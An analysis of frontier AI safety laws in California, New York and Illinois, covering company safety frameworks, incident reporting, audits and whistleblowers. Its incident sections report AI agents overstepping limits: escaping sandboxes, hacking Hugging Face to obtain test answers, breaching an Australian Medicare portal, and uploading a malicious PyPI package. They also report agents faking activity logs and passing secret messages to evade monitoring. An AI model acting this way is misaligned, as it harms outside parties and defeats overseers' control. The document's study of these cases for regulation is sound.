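The June document uses the European Union's terminology and does not mention the California Act, so it may not have replaced the December text in California. If it did, removing both limits would very likely be a material modification, and the Act would have required a published justification. The document gives no reasons for the change.

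*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, singled out xAI and the start-up Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most companies. Publication did not prevent xAI from later removing the numbers from its framework, though it did make the change visible.

### How reviewers scored the frameworks

The most detailed scoring covers the frameworks as they stood just before the California Act took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The reviewers supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasoning, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

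The median score was 18%, below what the companies' best practices showed was achievable. The benchmark was demanding, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods and most AI companies wrote their first framework after 2023. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, this kind of review rewards specific promises, which works against the legal incentive to be vague.

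Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the best available check on more recent developments, used evidence up to 3 June. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks "have weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The timing suggests that the laws helped to produce longer documents, but it is much less clear that they led companies to make firmer commitments.

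None of the nine companies in the same index earned better than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The grades cover technical risk assessment, governance and documented harms as well as the frameworks.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how open companies are more generally, including about training data, computing power and how people use their models. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers also changed the questions. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

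That edition came out before the California Act took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging the law. IBM's lead also shows the limits of a general index. Its models are small by frontier standards, and openness about training data reveals little about whether a company could contain a dangerous model. A frontier developer could comply fully with the California Act and still score badly on the index, because the Act does not require it to disclose training data or computing power.

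### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published the first well-known frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California Act. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. When Anthropic announced the framework, it praised the Act for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". It also said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

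On 24 February 2026, less than two months after the Act took effect, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped its best-known promise. The company had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, so the promise was weaker than many readers believed.

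Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Much depended on such judgements. Under the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

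On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promised to make the same case, though it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

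In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but came to see the change more favourably. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to leave it in place and then use the exception, and they value the reports for explaining why the company went ahead. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse course.

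The Risk Reports contain much more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on misaligned behaviour alone, according to its contents list, including a discussion of ways the assessment could be wrong. Williams and Freund consider the information broadly similar to what California expects in its confidential summaries, so the voluntary reports make public some of what the Act keeps confidential.

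The California Act probably had little direct effect on the change. Its 30-day rule applies to a company's frontier AI framework, and Anthropic had designated a different document for that purpose. A lawyer could argue that the voluntary policy also fits the Act's broad definition of a framework, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. If that argument failed, a company could keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary document and withdraw them without being legally required to explain why. Anthropic voluntarily explained its change in public.

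The false-statement rule applies whichever document a company uses. A developer that kept advertising a pause it did not intend to carry out could mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk. The rule may therefore encourage companies to openly withdraw unrealistic promises, which is more honest but leaves them with fewer commitments.

A clear benefit of the separate compliance framework is that it covers radiological risks, nuclear risks and cyber operations. Anthropic's new voluntary policy no longer covers the first two or mentions the third. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes all three, so Anthropic could not easily drop them from the compliance framework as well.

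By July, Anthropic had revised the voluntary policy four more times. One revision clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can thus act more cautiously than its published promises require, but customers and officials cannot rely on a voluntary pause because the company can end it at any time.

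### The European framework and model report

Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, and those that do can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

| | California Act | EU Code of Practice |
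|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus others the company identifies |
| Condition for going ahead | None beyond the company's own framework | The company must find the risks acceptable under criteria it has set in advance |
| Officials' access | The state reads what the company publishes, plus confidential internal-use summaries | The European Commission's AI Office receives the full framework and model report |
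| Public access | The framework, with justified redactions, and a transparency report | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| After release | A new report only for a substantially modified model | An updated report if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold |

California therefore requires more disclosure to the public than Europe does, but less to officials. In a European model report, a signatory must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. If users found a reliable way around the model's biology filters three months after release, the signatory would have to reconsider its report. California would require a new transparency report only if the developer substantially modified the model.

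OpenAI also commits to checking every six months whether the European reports on its most capable models need updating. It will skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code.

European rules can also strengthen American ones. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that companies can copy and adapt. When a company uses one document for both jurisdictions, as OpenAI does, promises it wrote for Europe can become enforceable in California. OpenAI's California framework includes a commitment not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, so the state could hold the company to it, even though no California statute requires that promise. But OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable, so the state would probably have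 to show that the company deployed a model despite judging its risk unacceptable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI firmly denied the first public accusation that it had broken the Act.

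## Reporting safety incidents to the state

Developers use frameworks and transparency reports to describe dangers they have considered in advance, and incident reports to tell the government what has gone wrong. Every frontier developer must file incident reports, whatever its revenue. But the legal definition of a reportable incident is narrow, and the best-known AI accidents of 2026 may all have fallen outside it.

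### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. In the California text archived by AGORA, the term covers four kinds of event:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
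4. a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, but developers do not have to report the theft of weights on its own. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model in January, the developer would not have to tell the state. If a criminal group used that copy in July to shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, the theft would become a critical safety incident, provided the developer could connect the death to the stolen copy. By then the state would have lost six months to prepare.

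Loss of control also counts as an incident only if someone is hurt. The statutes do not define "loss of control" or set a minimum severity for the injury. If a model ignored a shutdown command while running a factory and one worker broke a wrist, the developer would probably have to report it. The developer would not have to report the same failure if it destroyed $400 million of machinery but hurt nobody, because property damage counts only as part of a catastrophic risk, where the threshold is $1 billion.

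The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries also seems to apply to the second kind of incident. Suppose a chatbot gives expert help to someone who releases a nerve agent in a railway station and kills 20 people. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm reaches the threshold, so the developer would not have to report the incident. The state could still argue that there was a real risk of many more deaths, and that the 20 deaths are harm resulting from that risk.

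Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm, and not all deception qualifies. A model that hides a failed software test to get a better score doesn't count, because this reveals little about the risk of mass casualties. Deception that a test was designed to elicit doesn't count either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a harder case, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed-off computer system and make contact from outside. The model did so, then went further and built its own route to the wider internet. The exclusion would cover any deception that the challenge was designed to elicit, but it is less clear whether it would cover deception in the extra steps.

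Amendments to California's bill, made to address opponents' concerns, narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### The wider definition for whistleblowers

The California Act defines a critical safety incident a second time, in its chapter on whistleblowers. Under that definition, the theft of model weights also counts if it causes property damage or loss, and all four kinds of incident can involve any foundation model, including those below the compute threshold. Loss of control still counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

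The wider definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not add to what companies must report. The chapter covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who guards a smaller model's weights against thieves who might use them for bank fraud could be protected.

The engineer's disclosure must still concern a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If thieves used the weights to steal $300 million, the company would not have to report the theft, and an engineer who reported only that loss might not be protected under this chapter.

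### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's Act both allow 72 hours. The reporting periods also start at different points.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
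| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Suppose a developer's staff notice on 1 March 2027 that a model may have tampered with its monitoring in a way that would qualify as an incident. By noon on 4 March they have enough evidence for a reasonable belief, and on 20 March a full investigation confirms it. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by noon on 7 March. California's deadline is 19 March if the developer "discovered" the incident on 4 March, but 4 April if it discovered the incident only when the investigation confirmed it. The California Act does not define "discovered", so a company that investigates slowly might get more time to report.

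The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as the police, which may not be the office that handles AI reports. The rule has a gap because it covers an imminent risk only when the event already meets the definition of a "critical safety incident". If thieves stole a model's weights and announced an attack for the next day, the 24-hour rule would not apply on its literal wording, because nobody would have been hurt yet. It would apply if the attack had already injured one person and threatened others.

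None of these deadlines requires a developer to look for incidents. A company that never searches its records may never discover one, so the reporting period may never begin. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, which gives the state some basis for acting against a company that promises to search and doesn't. The state has no such basis for acting against smaller frontier developers, which do not need a framework.

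### What the state receives, and who can read it

California's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York and Illinois use the same list for their forms. A complete report could therefore read: "3 May 2027. A model deceived us and increased catastrophic risk. It altered the records our monitoring system uses. Internal use: yes." A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

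*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, lists questions that such a report would leave open. These include how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, how long detection took, and whether any of the harm was continuing. The California Act does not give the Office of Emergency Services its own power to demand the answers.

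Cal OES receives reports from developers and the public through a secure portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, such as a report from a hospital that suspects a model harmed a patient.

After that, the three states handle the reports somewhat differently:

- In California, the office or the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or suitable state agencies. They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety when they do.
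- In New York, the office may share reports with other governmental entities and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may weigh trade secrets but does not have to.
- In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report directly, along with the emergency management agency. Onward sharing follows California's rule.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist has no right to see them. California's legislature justified the exemption by saying that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

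The public learns much less about incidents. Each state must produce a yearly report, but it contains only anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the state has reviewed. California's report goes to the legislature and the governor, and the first is due in January 2027. An incident that a developer reports to Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in the state's yearly report for almost two years.

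Anonymity will be difficult to preserve because there are so few frontier developers. If California reviewed one incident in a year and described it in any detail, readers could probably guess the company. The office could prevent this by publishing only the number of incidents, but other developers would learn nothing from that.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

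OpenAI had switched off the usual safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to measure how well they could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to enter Hugging Face's systems in search of the answers to the test.

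The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

No one has reported a death, an injury or $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for reporting the incident. The statute excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, so KQED's reading, that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, is too broad. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company.

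The evidence of deception grew stronger after the hearing. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks very much like using a deceptive technique against the developer.

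The remaining condition is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to meet, since the damage was limited and almost any gain in capability makes some future disaster more likely. But an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and here hundreds of agents carried one out together. The statute does not specify whether the increase is relative to earlier models or to what the developer previously believed. Snow's answer was defensible on 10 August and became harder to defend once the METR findings were public. No court has ruled on the question.

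KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is not publicly known whether the company also filed a report with California under the Act.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information.

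OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, 29 days later, on 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the email until the next day. Australia's prime minister complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

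The breach fits best as a loss-of-control incident, but nobody was hurt. The published timeline does not mention the agent deceiving OpenAI, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the breach to California, and it is not publicly known whether it did so anyway.

If the definition had covered the breach, California would have required a report by 27 August at the latest, counting from the date by which OpenAI had recorded it. A 72-hour rule would have required one by 15 August. Neither deadline would necessarily have helped Australia, because the California Act does not require a developer to tell the victim of an incident and does not list foreign governments among the bodies to which the state may send a report. New York's reference to "other governmental entities" might include foreign governments.

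### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. An alignment assessment that Anthropic published in September added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An outside partner had built all the tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

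In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

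The incidents harmed data and computer systems, so again only deception could make them reportable. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions and found no attempt to evade oversight. If that is right, none of the four was a critical safety incident. Mission Local also reports that the Act did not cover the incidents Anthropic had disclosed by early September. Anthropic did not say in its assessment whether it reported any of the four to California.

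The Mythos 5 case is less clear than the others. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later ran new monitoring software over the record, that reasoning led the software to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Studies of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state. These findings could support an argument that the model misled its developer's monitoring. But the statute requires deceptive techniques used "to subvert" that monitoring, and a model that reasons badly in favour of finishing its task may not have that aim.

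Anthropic made this judgement about its own models. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff, but the California Act did not require that.

### Whether to require reports of near misses

In all these cases, the public learned what had happened because a company, a victim or a reporter chose to reveal it. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires reports only of mass casualties and enormous losses, the government learns little that it would not learn anyway. Officials need reports to work out whether a model was deceptive or whether a risk has grown, so it makes little sense to require proof of both before a developer has to report.

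Under one proposal, incident reports would cover the theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, even when no harm follows, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. The rationale is that a report currently takes a few sentences, so there is little reason to limit reporting to disasters. Less urgent events would have longer deadlines so that staff can deal with the problem first.

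Aviation offers a precedent. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA. In 1976, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others report errors and near misses confidentially. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system, removes names from the reports and publishes many of them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

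The aviation system is voluntary, but separate rules require aircraft operators to report certain serious events immediately, including a fire in flight, even if everyone lands safely. The AI laws require a report of a comparable event only if it harms someone.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft, so a report without names can hide who made a mistake and still be useful to others. A report about hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test would identify the developer immediately. Aviation also has a long-established understanding of what counts as a near miss, such as two aircraft passing too close together.

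The number of AI incidents that might need reporting could be enormous. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a second review found no cases of similar or worse severity beyond the four already known. A rule that covered every suspicious action would make the few reports that matter hard to find. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California must make early. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

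Defining a broader reporting duty can take years. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in critical industries to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. A serious loss of confidential information can qualify, even if nobody is hurt. But the duty depends on federal regulations that specify who must report and what counts. In June 2026, four years after the law passed, the Institute for Security and Technology observed that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The states avoided that delay by writing a narrow definition into their statutes, but this also made the definition harder to correct.

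The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI proposed a compromise in August, asking California to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The proposal would define these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

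This definition is fitted closely to the accidents that had just happened. It would probably cover the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. It is also much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk". But it would leave out a model that deceived its own developer without threatening an outsider, and it would not by itself require a report when a person stole the weights.

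### The case for and against secrecy

A detailed incident report could describe an unfixed software flaw or a method for escaping a sandbox, and publishing it too soon would help attackers. Companies may also write more candidly, and search their own records more willingly, if they don't expect competitors and plaintiffs to read the results. The federal cyber law encourages this candor by exempting reports from public-records requests and preventing plaintiffs from using them as evidence. The state AI laws also exempt reports from public-records requests, but their incident provisions don't prevent plaintiffs from using them as evidence.

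The events of July are a good argument for making incident reports public. Anthropic announced its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It mentioned that disclosure in its announcement and urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. Meta disclosed a breakout of its own at about the same time. A confidential report to California's government would not have alerted those companies unless officials had passed on the warning. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

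Secrecy also makes the law hard to judge. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the subject, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The state may share reports with legislators but is not required to.

Delaying publication would protect security better than keeping reports secret permanently. Developers could first report confidentially, and the state could publish an account without details such as working attack code once they had fixed the flaw. Arnold and Llerena similarly want governments to be able to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. The current laws let companies publish their own accounts but give them little reason to, because a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent.

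### How the European rules differ

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
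- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice adds deadlines, which run from the time the company learns that its model was involved.

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

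A developer whose model destroyed $400 million of factory machinery would have to report it within 15 days in Europe, but not in any of the three states. Europe also requires developers to report a theft of model weights within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt. New York allows 72 hours to report a single death caused by a loss of control, while Europe allows ten days. The European list has no direct equivalent of the American rule on deception, so if a model tampered with its developer's monitoring without causing a breach or other listed harm, the developer might have to report it only in the United States.

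European reports must also contain more, including the chain of events, the causes and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. They can include data on related near misses. The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Such reports would answer many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena raised about Hugging Face.

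The Hugging Face attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, though how the European duty applies is less clear for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have agreed to protect it. American officials could therefore learn from European officials about an incident that a California company had no duty to report to California.

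## Checking what companies say: audits, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Developers themselves write almost all the disclosures that the state laws require, including the reports of their own failures. A company that skipped a test or never searched its logs can publish a transparency report that looks just like a careful competitor's. To tell the two apart, officials need someone from outside to examine the company or an employee who is willing to talk. Illinois will require yearly audits, and California and Illinois both protect some employees who report dangers. None of the three states requires a developer to let anyone else test its models.

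### Auditing a company and evaluating a model

An auditor uses documents, logs and interviews to check whether a company did what it promised or what the law required. An evaluator tests the model to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold.

Suppose a developer promises to add filters to any model that helps untrained volunteers complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. In its study, volunteers complete 35% of the steps, so it releases the model without filters. An auditor could confirm that the study came before the release, that the published figure matches the internal records and that the right executives approved the decision. An evaluator might repeat the study with more time for volunteers to use the model and find that they complete 60%. The developer would pass the audit despite having released a dangerous model, because it followed a weak test.

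Evaluations are also limited, because each covers one version of one model and reveals little about whether the company protects the model's weights or listens to its staff.

Bommasani and colleagues distinguished evaluations by developers, by contractors that developers hire, and by third parties, in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July 2025. They favoured third parties partly because thousands of people with more varied backgrounds could take part, and partly because third parties have no contract with the developer to protect. By that standard, an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, as in Illinois, is closer to a contractor than to a third party.

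### The Illinois audit, step by step

The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to one section of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and the rules on redactions and false statements. The law firm Cooley describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, which is too broad. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident to the state. The auditor would still have to check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

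The developer picks the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hired several former safety researchers could qualify, and so could a small evaluation group. Either would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards for financial auditing, but frontier AI safety has no comparably settled set, so auditors will have considerable freedom to choose their methods.

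**Conflicts of interest.** A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so the rule may not cover an auditor that does other work for the developer. For example, an auditor that owns no shares in the developer might earn a fixed $1 million from the audit and another $5 million from testing the developer's models. It could lose much of that business by reporting something unwelcome.

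Financial auditors have also had conflicts of interest. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for consulting and other work than for the audit. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The Illinois Act has no such explicit ban and does not limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer, but it requires the audit report to disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit staff and how the auditor manages them.

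The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The auditor can therefore see whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a bad result. For security, the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The Act gives access to "materials" and does not mention the model, so a developer could argue that the auditor may read test results but not repeat the tests.

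The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. Suppose a developer promised to give outside testers four weeks with every model and did so for four releases, but allowed only nine days for the fifth. One auditor could find substantial compliance and list the fifth release as a material deviation, with an explanation and recommendations. Another could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion if the fifth model was by far the most capable.

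The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. It must explain the auditor's methods, list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to post a short summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website, and to send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. Both can request access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too, so officials may see no more than the public does. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected the state to obtain some.

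The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 for companies that already qualify, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer could hire its first auditor in November 2028, receive the report in May 2029 and publish it in June, nearly three years after Governor Pritzker signed the law.

### How California and New York dropped their audits

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits starting in 2026, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he later signed, had no audit requirement in early July 2025. The Assembly committee's amendments that month added yearly third-party audits to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

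The audit requirement lasted less than two months. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed its removal first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

Legislators also reduced what developers must disclose about outside testing. The July draft would have required developers to publish how much access each outside tester had before release, whether the tester was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on the assessment or on the tester's freedom to discuss it. The enacted law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could probably comply by writing that an outside firm tested the model for a week, even if the contract forbade the firm to publish its findings.

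New York's bill also required audits at one stage. In July 2025, the California committee called the audit requirement arguably the most significant difference between the two states' bills, although it cited an earlier version of New York's. The New York Act as amended does not require audits.

### Supply, standards and independence

Illinois will not need many qualified auditors, though opponents of mandatory audits can point to a shortage of them. On the evidence so far, four to seven companies are likely to be large frontier developers. If each audit took ten specialists three months, seven audits would need the equivalent of fewer than 18 specialists working full-time for a year. At $600,000 a year per specialist, one audit would cost $1.5 million, or 0.3% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

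Auditors who know enough to challenge a developer and have no ties to one will be hard to find, because developers recruit from the same small group. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, so this is no evidence of bias. But a rule that excluded everyone with past or future ties to a developer would leave very few candidates.

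California is trying to build a profession of AI evaluators before it requires audits. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that it sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and that a second law Newsom signed that month creates a registry of evaluators. An early version of the second law, AB 1405, would also have set minimum standards for any AI audit required by state law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

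Johnson reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, so the profession seems to accept that it needs rules. The letter does not show how many signatories could lead an audit of a frontier developer, and the usefulness of a registry depends on its conditions for entry.

Lawyers may make audits less candid. The law firm Cooley tells prospective clients that an audit can help them find weaknesses early and reassure customers, but warns that the report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and its findings could be used as evidence in lawsuits. It also advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications between a company and its lawyers out of court. These precautions are ordinary, but they give developers reason to prefer auditors who write cautiously.

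The best evidence on client capture comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

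The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about catastrophic risk. But Illinois has adopted only part of the system that worked. It forbids payment based on results, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year.

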